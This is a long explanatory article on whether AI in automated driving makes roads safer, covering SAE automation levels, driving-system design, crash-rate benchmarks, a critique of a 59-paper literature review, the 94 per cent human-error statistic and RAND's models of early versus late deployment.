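# Whether AI in automated driving makes roads safer or more dangerous

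## What AI does in a vehicle and how its safety is measured

Automated driving uses computers to do some or all of the steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road. Simple forms such as cruise control are decades old. Since the 2010s, engineers have increasingly built these systems with machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns its rules from large amounts of example data instead of following a programmer's instructions. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, had covered more than 200 million miles without a driver by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Carmakers also sell cars that steer and brake for long stretches while the driver watches.

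The World Health Organization estimated that road crashes killed 1.25 million people in 2013, according to the International Transport Forum's *Safer Roads with Automated Vehicles?* (2018). Much of the AI community, along with manufacturers, expects automation to reduce these deaths by removing human error. Many system-safety engineers, who study how a whole system can cause harm, expect it to bring new kinds of failure. Nascimento, Vismari and colleagues (2019) reviewed 59 papers in *A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence* and found 48 on the optimistic side and 11 on the other.

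### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, publishes the scale of driving automation that most researchers use. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation), according to the roles that the human and the machine have by design.

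If the car in front stops while the driver is looking away, automatic emergency braking can apply the brakes before the driver does. SAE does not count this as driving automation, because the system intervenes only for a moment and the person remains the driver throughout. The summary chart from SAE (2022) puts emergency braking at the bottom of the scale, beside blind-spot warnings.

On a motorway, the same driver might switch on adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed and a gap to the car ahead, and lane centring, which steers. Either feature alone is Level 1. Together they make Level 2, or partial automation, and the driver must supervise constantly. Under the SAE chart, that person is still driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". A driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, but is neglecting that role.

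Level 2 systems can differ widely in how much of the driving they do. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a newer group of products, often labelled "L2++", in which the driver enters a destination and the car handles steering, speed, lane choice and junctions all the way there. Its main example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The driver does almost nothing for most of the trip but remains responsible throughout.

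A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel is Level 4. No passenger ever has to take over, and the vehicle may have no steering wheel or pedals. It drives only within its operating conditions, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather it was designed for. Waymo, for example, opened in Austin in March 2025 with a bounded area and widened it as local results came in. A Level 5 vehicle would drive everywhere in all conditions. Level 3 falls between the supervised car and the robotaxi. A Level 3 feature, such as a traffic-jam chauffeur, does the driving but can ask the person to take over.

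"Driver assistance" is SAE's name for Level 1, but in ordinary use it covers every feature that warns, brakes or steers while a human remains the driver, including emergency braking and partial automation. The level applies to the feature in use, not to the car. The same vehicle can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 on the slip road a minute later, so a crash record is of little use unless it shows which features were switched on.

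### From the kerb to the brakes

If a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres in front of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, the car will reach them in a little over two seconds. In the classical design described by Nebot and Berrio Perez, the software has to complete four tasks in that time.

The first is perception. Software turns raw readings from cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, into a description of the surroundings, such as a pedestrian 30 metres ahead moving left at walking pace. Learned models are best suited to this task. Engineers show a neural network many images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and adjust it until it marks new images correctly. The network can still miss someone or put them in the wrong place.

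The software then predicts the paths of everyone nearby over the next several seconds. The pedestrian, for example, may keep walking, freeze, or step back. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, report that learned models are now widely used for this, typically ones that output several possible futures and account for how road users react to one another. No model can be certain, because it cannot observe where the pedestrian intends to go.

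The planning system then decides whether the car should brake hard, slow gently, or steer around the pedestrian. The car's behavior depends on how its designers connect prediction to planning. If the forecast assumes that the pedestrian will respond to the approaching car, the planner can count on the pedestrian stopping, and the car drives more aggressively. If the forecast leaves out the car's own plan, the car gives way more readily. Ullrich and colleagues describe current research as an attempt to find a middle ground between these approaches. Learned models were adopted later in planning than in perception, where hand-written rules had never worked as well as they did in planning.

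Control, the last step, converts the chosen path into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure. It is one of the better-understood steps, and conventional control engineering can handle it, though researchers have also tried learned controllers. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels nearly seven metres during a half-second delay at any step.

Some driver assistance needs no AI. A basic emergency brake can work from a radar distance and a fixed threshold. The case for machine learning gets stronger as the vehicle takes on more of the judgment. Ullrich and colleagues compare two scenes in which the perception system detects the same stretch of empty road. In the first, a motorway has a queue in the right-hand lane and the empty lane is free to use. In the second, lessons have just ended at a school with a bus waiting across the street, and children may run out between parked cars. A safe speed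 on the motorway could kill someone outside the school. For scenes like these, Waymo uses a vision-language model, which is related to the models behind chatbots and takes in camera images. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane, where the sensors detect room to pass but the model identifies a reason to turn around.

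### Separate modules and end-to-end networks

When engineers build the four steps as separate modules, each passes a fixed kind of message to the next, so they can test, repair or replace one module without changing the others. But Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers may optimize a perception module for detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning, and that passing messages between modules can discard information the sensors captured. For example, if the message contains only an object's type, position and speed, the planner cannot take into account that a pedestrian is looking at a phone.

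An end-to-end design removes the fixed messages. In its purest form, one network turns sensor data into steering and acceleration. Engineers train it by measuring how far its driving departs from the driving they want, then adjusting every part of the network to reduce the difference. In the two-stage training that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, the network first copies competent human drivers, then practises rare and dangerous situations, many of them in simulation, with rewards for wider safety margins. Tesla adopted an end-to-end design in 2024 with version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network.

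The two designs have grown closer in practice. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo argues that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, not how its network is structured. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* develops this point at length. Waymo's own system has three large learned parts. One quickly combines the sensor readings and locates each object, a vision-language model interprets the scene more slowly, and a decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path. Waymo trains all three together, passing corrections back through all of them. A separate layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it.

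Waymo calls that last layer non-negotiable. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company objects to pure end-to-end networks because engineers cannot easily find out how they reached a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that such networks did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has argued for end-to-end networks, saying that modules were easier to debug but that human values proved very hard to write into code. Waymo and Tesla are competitors, and Axios noted that the standard Waymo wants for the industry would also favour Waymo's head start.

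A driving system's design affects what engineers can test. In a modular system, an engineer can check whether the list of detected objects includes a pedestrian. A pure end-to-end network has no such list, so the engineer can judge only how the vehicle drives. Even a modular system is hard to check part by part once its modules feed back into one another. Ullrich and colleagues warn that every value passing between modules can be within its permitted range while the loop as a whole produces bad behaviour.

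### Component studies and system studies

A component study evaluates one part of the driving system on that part's own task, such as detecting pedestrians. One paper in the collection of Nascimento and colleagues applied three image classification methods to pedestrian detection, reported success with one, and proposed faster computation as the next step. Such studies usually measure the share of real pedestrians that the software finds and the share of its detections that are real. Neither score measures whether the car brakes in time, which also depends on the rest of the system, or whether drivers pay less attention when their car has a good pedestrian detector.

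A system study evaluates the whole vehicle in use, including any human driver or remote staff and the traffic around it. In 2026, Eric Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. They found 68 per cent fewer involvements in crashes serious enough to report to the police. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises the result. Because the figure measures the system as a whole, it doesn't show which part of the car accounts for the difference, and it holds only for that company's cars on those roads in those years.

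### Crash rates, and what "safer" compares

Engineering standards define safety as a limit on risk rather than a complete absence of accidents. The broadest definition collected in *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* is freedom from unacceptable risk. The car industry's own standard, ISO 26262, is narrower and concerns unreasonable risk from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. If a car hits a pedestrian because its detector was trained on few images of people in long dark coats, the detector has not malfunctioned in that sense. A crash count would still include the collision, because it covers crashes of any cause.

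Crash counts alone mislead, however, because a fleet that doubles its mileage will have about twice as many crashes even if it drives exactly as before. Researchers therefore divide crashes by distance driven to get a crash rate, usually per million miles. Since 2021, a US rule called the Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving partial automation or driverless systems to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Because those reports don't include mileage, *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cautions against treating them as estimates of risk. Only a few operators publish their mileage, as Jang notes, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most companies.

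Suppose an automated fleet drives 10 million miles and has 20 crashes, a rate of 2 per million miles. Human drivers in the comparison group drive 100 million miles and have 500 crashes, a rate of 5 per million miles. The rate ratio is the automated rate divided by the human rate, 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, which means the automated fleet has 60 per cent fewer crashes per mile. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio above 1 would mean the automated fleet has more crashes per mile.

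The result depends heavily on the human benchmark, the human crash rate chosen for comparison. Suppose the 5 above is an average for human drivers who split their miles evenly between city streets and motorways, and who crash 8 times per million miles on the streets and twice on the motorways. The fleet's 2 crashes per million miles would then be a quarter of the human rate if it drove only on city streets, but equal to the human rate if it drove only on motorways.

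| Where the fleet drove | Human rate there | Fleet's rate | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets only | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Half and half | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Motorways only | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |

The 60 per cent improvement over the average was not real if the fleet drove only on motorways, and was an underestimate if it drove only on city streets.

The choice of human drivers for comparison matters as much as the choice of roads. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, compared its first million driverless miles with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, for whom researchers had estimated one crash every 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises the assumptions behind that estimate for making the human drivers look worse than they were, which makes any automated fleet look better by comparison.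 The benchmark could also be stricter than the average driver, whose record includes drunk and exhausted drivers. For questions of liability, the safety researcher Philip Koopman has proposed the standard of an attentive and unimpaired "reasonable human driver". That standard is harder to meet, and harder to calculate because nobody records mileage separately for attentive drivers. *RAVE Checklist* (2025), a set of recommendations from academic, insurance and industry researchers, exists largely to deal with such problems and describes the basic method as comparing the automated fleet with a representative benchmark fleet.

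The remaining choice is how severe a crash must be to count. The Standing General Order requires companies to report even crashes that no human driver would mention to the police. Jang used a language model to apply a written test of what a reasonable person would report to 2,450 reports on automated vehicles, and only 475, about one in five, clearly passed. Comparing all 2,450 with police records of human crashes makes automated vehicles look several times worse than a like-for-like count would.

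Comparing only serious crashes solves that problem, but serious crashes are rare, so the estimates are less certain. Even with 20 crashes in 10 million miles, as in the invented example, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.1 crashes per million miles, or roughly 0.24 to 0.62 times the human rate. Deaths are much harder to compare. If human drivers had one fatal crash every 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would still have about a nine in ten chance of completing its 10 million miles without one.

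## What a count of the research literature found

In 2018 driverless cars had covered too few miles for a useful rate ratio, but researchers had been publishing on the subject for three decades. Nascimento and colleagues counted 48 optimistic papers and 11 warnings in that literature. Six of the ten researchers on the study belong to the Safety Analysis Group at the University of São Paulo, and the other four work for Ericsson, the telecoms company that funded the project. They posted a preprint in 2019 and published a revised version, with the same counts, in a transport engineering journal in December 2020.

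### From 4,870 papers to 59

The team searched seven databases for papers that combined the word "safety" with a term for AI and a term for self-driving vehicles, such as "driverless" or "automated car". The search returned 4,870 entries, 3,999 of them from SpringerLink, because that database could not limit a search to titles, abstracts and keywords. Once the team applied the limit themselves, 230 entries remained, and removing duplicates left 97. They then dropped book chapters, editorials, notes and reports, which left 86, and a check for relevance reduced these to 59. The 59 papers date from 1987 to early 2018, and 51 of them appeared from 2012 onwards.

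These rules excluded some relevant evidence. A psychology study that timed how long drivers take to retake the wheel would not appear in the sample if it called the system "automation" without mentioning AI. Official crash investigations would not appear either, because the team left out reports.

The researchers then coded each paper "decrease" if it presented AI as lowering the safety risk or "increase" if it presented AI as raising it. They had no code for a paper that found both effects or took no view. They settled the codes by agreement and do not report how often they disagreed at first. Some papers fit the scheme badly. In one of the 48, from 2012, Zohdy and Rakha simulated four driverless cars crossing a junction without traffic lights. The preprint's appendix lists their result as a 65 per cent cut in delay, which is not a measure of safety.

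The 48 papers (81 per cent) on the positive side are mostly about parts of the car. By the preprint's count, 21 concern sensors and perception, such as detecting lanes, pedestrians, traffic lights and speed bumps. Another 13 concern navigation and control. Six are about preventing faults, such as with software that spots cyber-attacks or failing sensors. Four are about the human driver, and four propose general frameworks.

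The 11 warnings (19 per cent) address different topics. Five are about forecasting faults, meaning the testing and validation that would let engineers estimate how often a system will fail. Four deal with ethics and policy, and two with dependability and trust.

### Where the 11 warnings fall

Nascimento and colleagues next sorted the papers using a diagram of the driving task, adapted from one by a consortium of carmakers. It has boxes for machine perception, machine control, the actuators that move the steering and brakes, the vehicle, the environment and the human. The human is a single box because human behaviour is messy and people interact with most of the other parts. They classed papers that fitted no single box under the system as a whole, and assigned no papers to the actuators, the vehicle or the environment. The preprint's table gives the rest as follows.

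| Part of the driving system | AI lowers risk | AI raises risk |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 21 | 0 |
| Control | 13 | 0 |
| Human in the loop | 6 | 0 |
| Whole system | 8 | 11 |
| Total | 48 | 11 |

All 40 papers on a single part are positive. The 19 papers on the whole system are split, with a majority of warnings.

Chance alone would almost never produce this table. Suppose someone scattered the 11 warnings at random over the 59 papers. Mathematicians write C(59,11) for the number of ways to choose 11 papers out of 59, which is about 280 billion. The number of ways to choose all 11 from the 19 system papers is C(19,11), or 75,582. The probability is therefore

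C(19,11) ÷ C(59,11) = 75,582 ÷ 280 billion, or about 1 in 3.7 million.

Placing the warnings at random one at a time gives the same answer. The first has a 19 in 59 chance of landing on a system paper, the second has an 18 in 58 chance if the first did, and so on down to 9 in 49. On average, random placement would leave seven or eight warnings among the 40 single-part papers.

However, the calculation assumes that a paper's place on the diagram is unrelated to its conclusion, which isn't true given how the team sorted the papers.

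### Whether the sorting produced the pattern

The team first sorted the papers by verdict. Within each of the two sets, they grouped similar papers, gave each group a topic label, and matched the topics to the diagram. The 11 warnings therefore fell into three topics that contained no positive papers, and all three were matched to the whole system. Hardly any other match was possible, because a paper on how to certify a self-driving car, or on whom it should endanger in an unavoidable crash, is about the car as a whole.

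If the papers on each topic were placed on the diagram together, the calculation should count topics instead of papers. There are eight topics, five positive and three negative. Four or five of them are at system level, depending on where the fault-prevention papers go. The probability that all three negative topics would be at system level by chance is between 1 in 14 and 1 in 6, which is not remarkable.

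Safety researchers' habits have the same effect. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states a principle of the field, that engineers should look for hazards in the whole system rather than in its components. Its example is software that predicts where crime will occur. Developers can adjust the model until it passes a test for bias, but if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, officers will still make more arrests there, and those arrests become data for the next model. A researcher trained this way who distrusts a pedestrian detector will probably write about the car, the driver and the street, so a coder will file the paper under the whole system.

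Some of the 11 papers could have been put in other categories, though. Meltz and Guterman proposed a way to estimate how often a vehicle's navigation algorithm would cause a fatal accident, and navigation is only one part of the car. Lugano wrote about virtual assistants inside the car, a subject close to the human driver. McAllister and colleagues argued that learned models should pass their uncertainty to the decision-making software instead of a single hard answer, which is largely a point about perception. If those three papers moved, eight of the 11 warnings would remain among 16 system papers. The probability of eight or more landing there by chance is about 1 in 1,650, which is still low but about two thousand times higher than under the original classification.

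A cleaner test would have some coders assign each paper to a part of the vehicle without knowing its verdict, and others judge the verdict. Without that, the split describes only what this literature discussed. Researchers who built parts reported improvements, in large part because of how they test parts, while researchers who raised concerns wrote about whole vehicles. The 40 positive papers do not show that perception or control software adds no risk, because hardly any researchers in the sample looked for it.

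### Counts that disagree

The review's text reverses the result of its main comparison. The sentence summarizing the table says that studies of distinct components "solely understand AI can increase the safety risk". The table shows the opposite, and according to the next sentence, too few studies look critically at components. The journal version by Nascimento and colleagues keeps the wording unchanged. "Increase" is almost certainly a slip for "decrease", and an easy one to make because the team's code "increase" means more risk, while the preprint's table lists the positive papers under "Increase Safety".

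The preprint's counts are also inconsistent. A table sorts the papers by component, and a later passage lists the problem each paper tackled, component by component. The totals in that passage match neither the table nor the passage's own lists.

| Part of the driving system | Preprint, table | Preprint, total in the text | Preprint, papers listed in the text | Journal, total in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
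| Perception | 21 | 21 | 28 | 28 |
| Control | 13 | 17 | 11 | 11 |
| Human in the loop | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Whole system | 19 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 59 | 61 | 59 | 59 |

The team corrected these totals in the journal version to match the lists, but a few paragraphs earlier the article still gives 19 system papers and 40 component papers. Most of the difference comes from the six fault-prevention papers, which are listed under perception.

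With the smaller figure of 15 system papers, the probability that random scatter would produce the split falls to 1,365 in 280 billion, or about 1 in 205 million, though the objection about sorting applies equally here. The smaller figure also leaves only four positive papers about the whole system. All four propose concepts or frameworks, and none reported experimental results. One is a 1990 Japanese proposal for motorway cruising.

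A smaller error is that the preprint's topic table lists two reference numbers under two topics each, so it cites 57 separate works, not 59. At least one verdict also looks wrong. The review counts as a warning a paper by Bahram and colleagues, which simulated motorway traffic with a growing share of highly automated vehicles. But the appendix records that safety may improve considerably if engineers tune the vehicles properly. Moving the paper to the other side would make the totals 49 and 10, which would not change the overall result.

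### What 59 papers can show

The count gives every paper the same weight. One of the 48 positive papers is Robert Simpson's 1987 overview of a US military programme in computer vision, which set out plans but had no results. Another, from 2005, describes simulated drivers that Gallego and colleagues bred in a video game over 50 generations. The drivers learned to take gentle curves but still had trouble with sharp ones and sometimes hit the edge of the track. Philip Koopman, who proposed the "reasonable human driver" standard, wrote or co-wrote two of the 11 warnings. Both totals also depend on how many people have funding and have software to write about.

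Most of these papers also lacked firm results. Of the 59, 45 came from conferences and 14 from journals. Nascimento and colleagues write that "some papers start with a promise and finish with more promises", and they found that practical results were concentrated in perception. Even in perception, a system could perform worse on data that wasn't used to develop it. Dominguez-Sanchez and colleagues trained a network to recognise which way a pedestrian was moving. It was right 94 per cent of the time on the images they used to tune it and 79 per cent on the test set.

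Going by the findings in the preprint's appendix, none of the 11 papers that warned of danger measured an increase in crashes or injuries. Koopman's two papers explain why it is hard to validate machine learning to the level that cars require. Lacher and colleagues used two thought experiments to argue that people would struggle to trust the judgment of increasingly autonomous systems. Kumfer and Burgess ran a simulation in which a car had to choose between crash types under different ethical theories, and found that a utilitarian rule might reduce deaths. The 11 papers mostly argued that nobody knew how to demonstrate safety, which is a serious problem but isn't evidence of harm.

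The search ended in April 2018. Of the papers that named a technique, 13 used neural networks, most of them small by current standards. Ten used support vector machines, which learn a boundary between categories, and five used fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth such as "fairly close". The end-to-end networks and vision-language models in the Tesla and Waymo systems of 2026 came later, so the accuracy figures in the positive papers are weak evidence about cars now on the road. Nine of the 11 warnings name no technique and discuss AI in general. Because they are so general, these warnings go out of date more slowly, but nobody can check them against a particular system.

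### Two mindsets

The team had expected AI researchers and safety researchers to disagree about what AI does to risk on the road. *Concerns on the Differences Between AI and System Safety Mindsets* (Nascimento, Vismari and colleagues, 2018) reported an "important misalignment" between the two groups. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, the paper defined a mindset as a set of assumptions and methods so established in a group that its members have a strong incentive to keep them. The claim was based on an exploratory reading of the literature, and the paper also cited official investigations of the fatal crashes involving a Tesla in Florida in 2016 and an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018.

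In the full review, the team write that the count confirms their earlier impressions. The confirmation is not independent, because 12 of the 28 works they cited in 2018 are also among the 59 papers. Five of those 12 are warnings and seven are positive. The same people, with the same expectation, also read and coded the sample.

The review also doesn't have enough information to support a claim about research communities, because the team coded each paper's verdict, topic, technique, problem, findings and future work, but not its authors' field. Place of publication is a rough substitute, and it doesn't clearly separate the communities. Four of the 11 warnings, including the one by McAllister and colleagues, appeared at AI conferences or at symposia and workshops attached to them. Some AI researchers were clearly worried in public, so the communities may differ more in what they usually study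 than in what their members believe.

### Later reviews

No later review appears to have repeated the count with the same coding. Several related reviews cover how to make AI systems safe, but not whether the systems have made driving safer. *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems* (Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues, 2022) comes from the same São Paulo group as the earlier review, and three of its four authors worked on both. It surveys the state of the art in safety assurance, starting from 5,090 references that relate safety to AI. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* sorts its sources into established and new assessment methods. Its selection rules exclude papers about improving a system with AI, which would remove most of the 48, and papers about ethics, which would remove four of the 11.

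The closest comparison is *Safety Implications of Higher Levels of Automated Vehicles* by Tafidis, Farah and colleagues (2022), which sorts studies by their conclusions. They looked for studies that estimated how SAE Level 4 and 5 vehicles would change road safety. They screened more than 4,000 records, read 27 in full and kept 24, all from 2014 to 2020. Unlike Nascimento and colleagues, they allowed a study to have more than one conclusion. Twenty studies reported a benefit, eight reported harm and six reported a neutral or other result. Only one study reported nothing but harm. If each study had been coded as showing either benefit or harm, the other seven that reported harm would have had to be placed in just one of those categories.

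All 24 studies examine whole vehicles in traffic, and most report positive findings. This counts against generalising from the São Paulo result that studies taking a wider view reach gloomier conclusions. In this sample, the findings depended on the method. Fifteen studies used traffic simulation, eight analysed past accidents and one used a crash prediction model. All eight studies that found harm used simulation. If those eight had been drawn at random from the 24, the chance that all of them would be simulations would be about 1 in 114.

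In a traffic simulation, automated cars interact with other traffic and can make it less safe. The software cannot produce crashes, so researchers count conflicts, or near-collisions. Conflicts rose mainly when the modellers set automated cars to follow the vehicle ahead more closely than people do. Four studies found harm at junctions or roundabouts, and four found it when automated cars were still a small share of traffic.

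An accident analysis starts with records of past crashes. The researchers list what automation should be able to do, match each ability to a type of crash, and remove the crashes it ought to prevent. Several of these studies assumed that the technology works without fault in all weather, and several left out any new crashes it might cause. Under both assumptions, the estimated number of crashes can only go down. Tafidis and colleagues conclude that automated vehicles could improve safety, but that the evidence rests mainly on assumptions about how the vehicles will behave. None of the 24 studies used a field test or a full evaluation of such vehicles on real roads.

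## Arguments and forecasts made before the crash data existed

Until a company had driven enough miles for a useful comparison of its vehicles' crash rate with that of human drivers, people had to judge automated driving by other evidence. Optimists used records of how human drivers crash. Pessimists used experience with automation in industrial plants and aircraft, and what engineers knew about proving software safe.

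### The human-error argument

Supporters of automated driving argued that human error plays a part in nearly all crashes and that a computer does not drink, tire or look away, so replacing the driver would prevent most crashes. This conclusion also depends on the computer making few new mistakes, an assumption that supporters often left out. The International Transport Forum found that most writers accepted the conclusion uncritically, and that many expected crashes to fall by about 90 per cent.

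The usual evidence that automated driving would make roads safer is the claim that human error causes 94 per cent of crashes. The number comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a short statistical note on a survey from 2005 to 2007. Investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, which NHTSA weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. For each crash they normally recorded one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the impact. They assigned it to a driver in 94 per cent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 per cent and to the road or weather in 2 per cent. In the rest, the reason was unknown.

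NHTSA describes the critical reason as often the last failure in a chain of events, and states that it is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. Suppose a driver with worn tyres enters a badly signed bend too fast and slides off the road. If an investigator records "too fast for the curve" as the one critical reason, the total leaves out the tyres and the sign. The survey was especially likely to miss vehicle faults because investigators only looked at the outside of the vehicles. Even so, a resident arguing against vehicle safety inspections cited the figure to Maine's legislature as the share of accidents "caused by drivers", and attached a copy of the note.

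The 94 per cent figure also leaves out the crashes that drivers avoided. The United States had 1.20 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, or one for every 83 million miles, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo researchers. People drove nearly all of those miles, and while they do almost all the driving, the last failure in almost all crashes will be theirs, however well they drive. If computers took over, computer failures would become the most common critical reason, whether crashes had risen or fallen.

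The International Transport Forum adds that investigators often infer human error from the absence of a mechanical or road defect. Estimates of the share of crashes that involve fatigue range from under 5 per cent to nearly 40 per cent, depending on the method. Pedestrians and cyclists, whom automated driving does not replace, also make some of the errors. Despite these objections, most crashes do involve human error. An American study that recorded drivers continuously also found it in nearly 90 per cent of more than 1,000 crashes, but this doesn't show that a machine would have prevented them.

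### How many crashes an alert machine would prevent

In NHTSA's survey, 41 per cent of the drivers' critical reasons were failures to notice something in time. Another 33 per cent were bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions, which an automated car could also make. In 2020, to separate the two kinds of error, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) sorted the driver errors in more than 5,000 of the survey's case files into five groups: sensing, predicting, planning, execution and incapacitation. They then imagined that every vehicle was self-driving, and assumed that this would prevent crashes due only to sensing errors and crashes with an incapacitated driver.

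According to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), automation would prevent about a third of crashes, since sensing errors alone accounted for 23 per cent and incapacitation for 10 per cent. A chart in IIHS's *Human error and self-driving cars* (2020) attributes another 61 per cent to poor driving decisions, including speeding and misjudging what others will do. Vehicle failures and unknown causes make up the last 6 per cent. The institute concluded that two-thirds of crashes might remain if designers let cars take the same risks as people.

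Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition that includes self-driving companies, objected the same day. PAVE's *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020) points out that companies can program cars never to speed or break traffic laws, behaviour to which the study attributed 38 per cent of crashes. Adding those to the original third gives 72 per cent. The statement describes the IIHS figure as a share of road deaths, but the institute had counted crashes, most of which are not fatal. Insurance Journal's *Autonomous Car Makers Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crashes* (2020) reported that PAVE also called determining crash avoidance rates "fundamentally speculative", an objection that applies equally to PAVE's own 72 per cent.

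Most of the disagreement is about how companies will program their cars. A company can choose to make its cars obey the law, as PAVE argued, but it might not, as the institute argued. NHTSA later oversaw a recall of a driving automation system that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. That system had a human supervisor, so the recall does not directly test PAVE's claim about self-driving cars, but it shows that commercial developers sometimes automate illegal human driving habits.

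Both estimates assume a fully automated fleet with flawless sensors and no new kinds of crash. By the same reasoning, automated cars that did only half the driving would prevent roughly half as many crashes, because half of the inattentive drivers would still be at the wheel. The actual reduction could therefore be smaller than the IIHS third, which reports often present as the cautious figure. It could also be larger. Teoh and colleagues later measured a 68 per cent reduction for Waymo's cars, which drive among human drivers. That is about twice the IIHS figure, though one company's record can't confirm either forecast for the whole country.

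### Early or late deployment

If automated cars will eventually be much safer, regulators have to decide how safe they must be before the public can buy them. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, built a model to compare the options. Users enter their own assumptions about how quickly automated cars spread and improve, how much travel grows, and how safe ordinary cars become. The model then estimates annual road deaths with and without automation. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that it does not make predictions.

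The core of such a calculation is simple:

deaths in a year = miles driven × [(human share of miles × human death rate) + (automated share × automated death rate)]

The United States had 39,345 road deaths in 2024. If automated cars drove a tenth of the miles at a death rate 10 per cent below that of human drivers, deaths would fall by 1 per cent, or about 390 a year. If they drove 80 per cent of the miles at a rate 90 per cent lower, deaths would fall by 72 per cent, or about 28,000 a year.

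Kalra and Groves modeled 500 possible futures, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) used two of them to present the study to the public.

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | About 90% safer |
| Year the cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Years to reach 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
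| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early launch saved more lives in the short term in most of the 500 futures, and in the long term in all of them.

A rough calculation shows where the gap comes from. If the automated share of miles and the safety of the early cars both rise at a constant rate, and deaths without automation stay level, the early launch prevents about 21 years' worth of road deaths by 2070 and the late launch about 11, close to the ratio between RAND's two totals. The early launch does better mainly because sales start 20 years sooner. Even if buyers in 2040 switched to the late cars overnight, the late launch would barely catch up. But if the early cars never became more than 10 per cent safer, they would prevent only about 2.4 years' worth of deaths, far fewer than the late launch.

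The result therefore depends heavily on the cars improving after launch. Kalra and Groves expected this because learned software improves with varied driving experience, and cars sold to the public collect more of it than a test fleet does. Companies might instead get most of that improvement from simulation and small fleets, in which case waiting would do less harm than the model suggests, though it would still delay sales. The improvement could also stall.

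Another weakness is the starting point, because a regulator can't easily confirm that a new car is 10 per cent safer than a human driver. RAND's own researchers Kalra and Paddock had calculated in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating reliability by test driving would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. A car approved as slightly safer could therefore be slightly more dangerous. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had argued that even a car slightly worse than people might save more lives in the end, if developers used its early years on the road to improve it quickly. The benefit would then depend entirely on that improvement, and the people killed in the meantime would not share in it.

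Kalra warned that a public backlash after one bad crash could stop the industry and cause the greatest loss of life, so she thought the right threshold lay somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, called the analysis "deeply speculative" because nobody agreed on how to compare automated cars with human drivers (Medical Xpress, 2017). RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, and said he had no influence on the work.

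Airbags are a precedent for launching automated driving early. Scanlon and colleagues cite one estimate that airbag deployments had killed 320 people by the start of 2009, and another that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. Engineers made airbags less dangerous by repeatedly redesigning them. However, automated drivers can cause crashes, unlike airbags, which act only during them.

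The argument is still used in politics. Zipper (2026), in a Bloomberg essay disputing claims that robotaxis will transform road safety, says it implies that any regulation that slows them down is killing people. RAND's model supports that conclusion only when the regulation delays cars that are already safer or soon will be.

### The tasks left to people

The RAND scenarios leave out the driver who must take over when the car fails. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had studied the problem of human takeover in industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that automating a process can make the operator's problems worse, because designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be the difficult ones.

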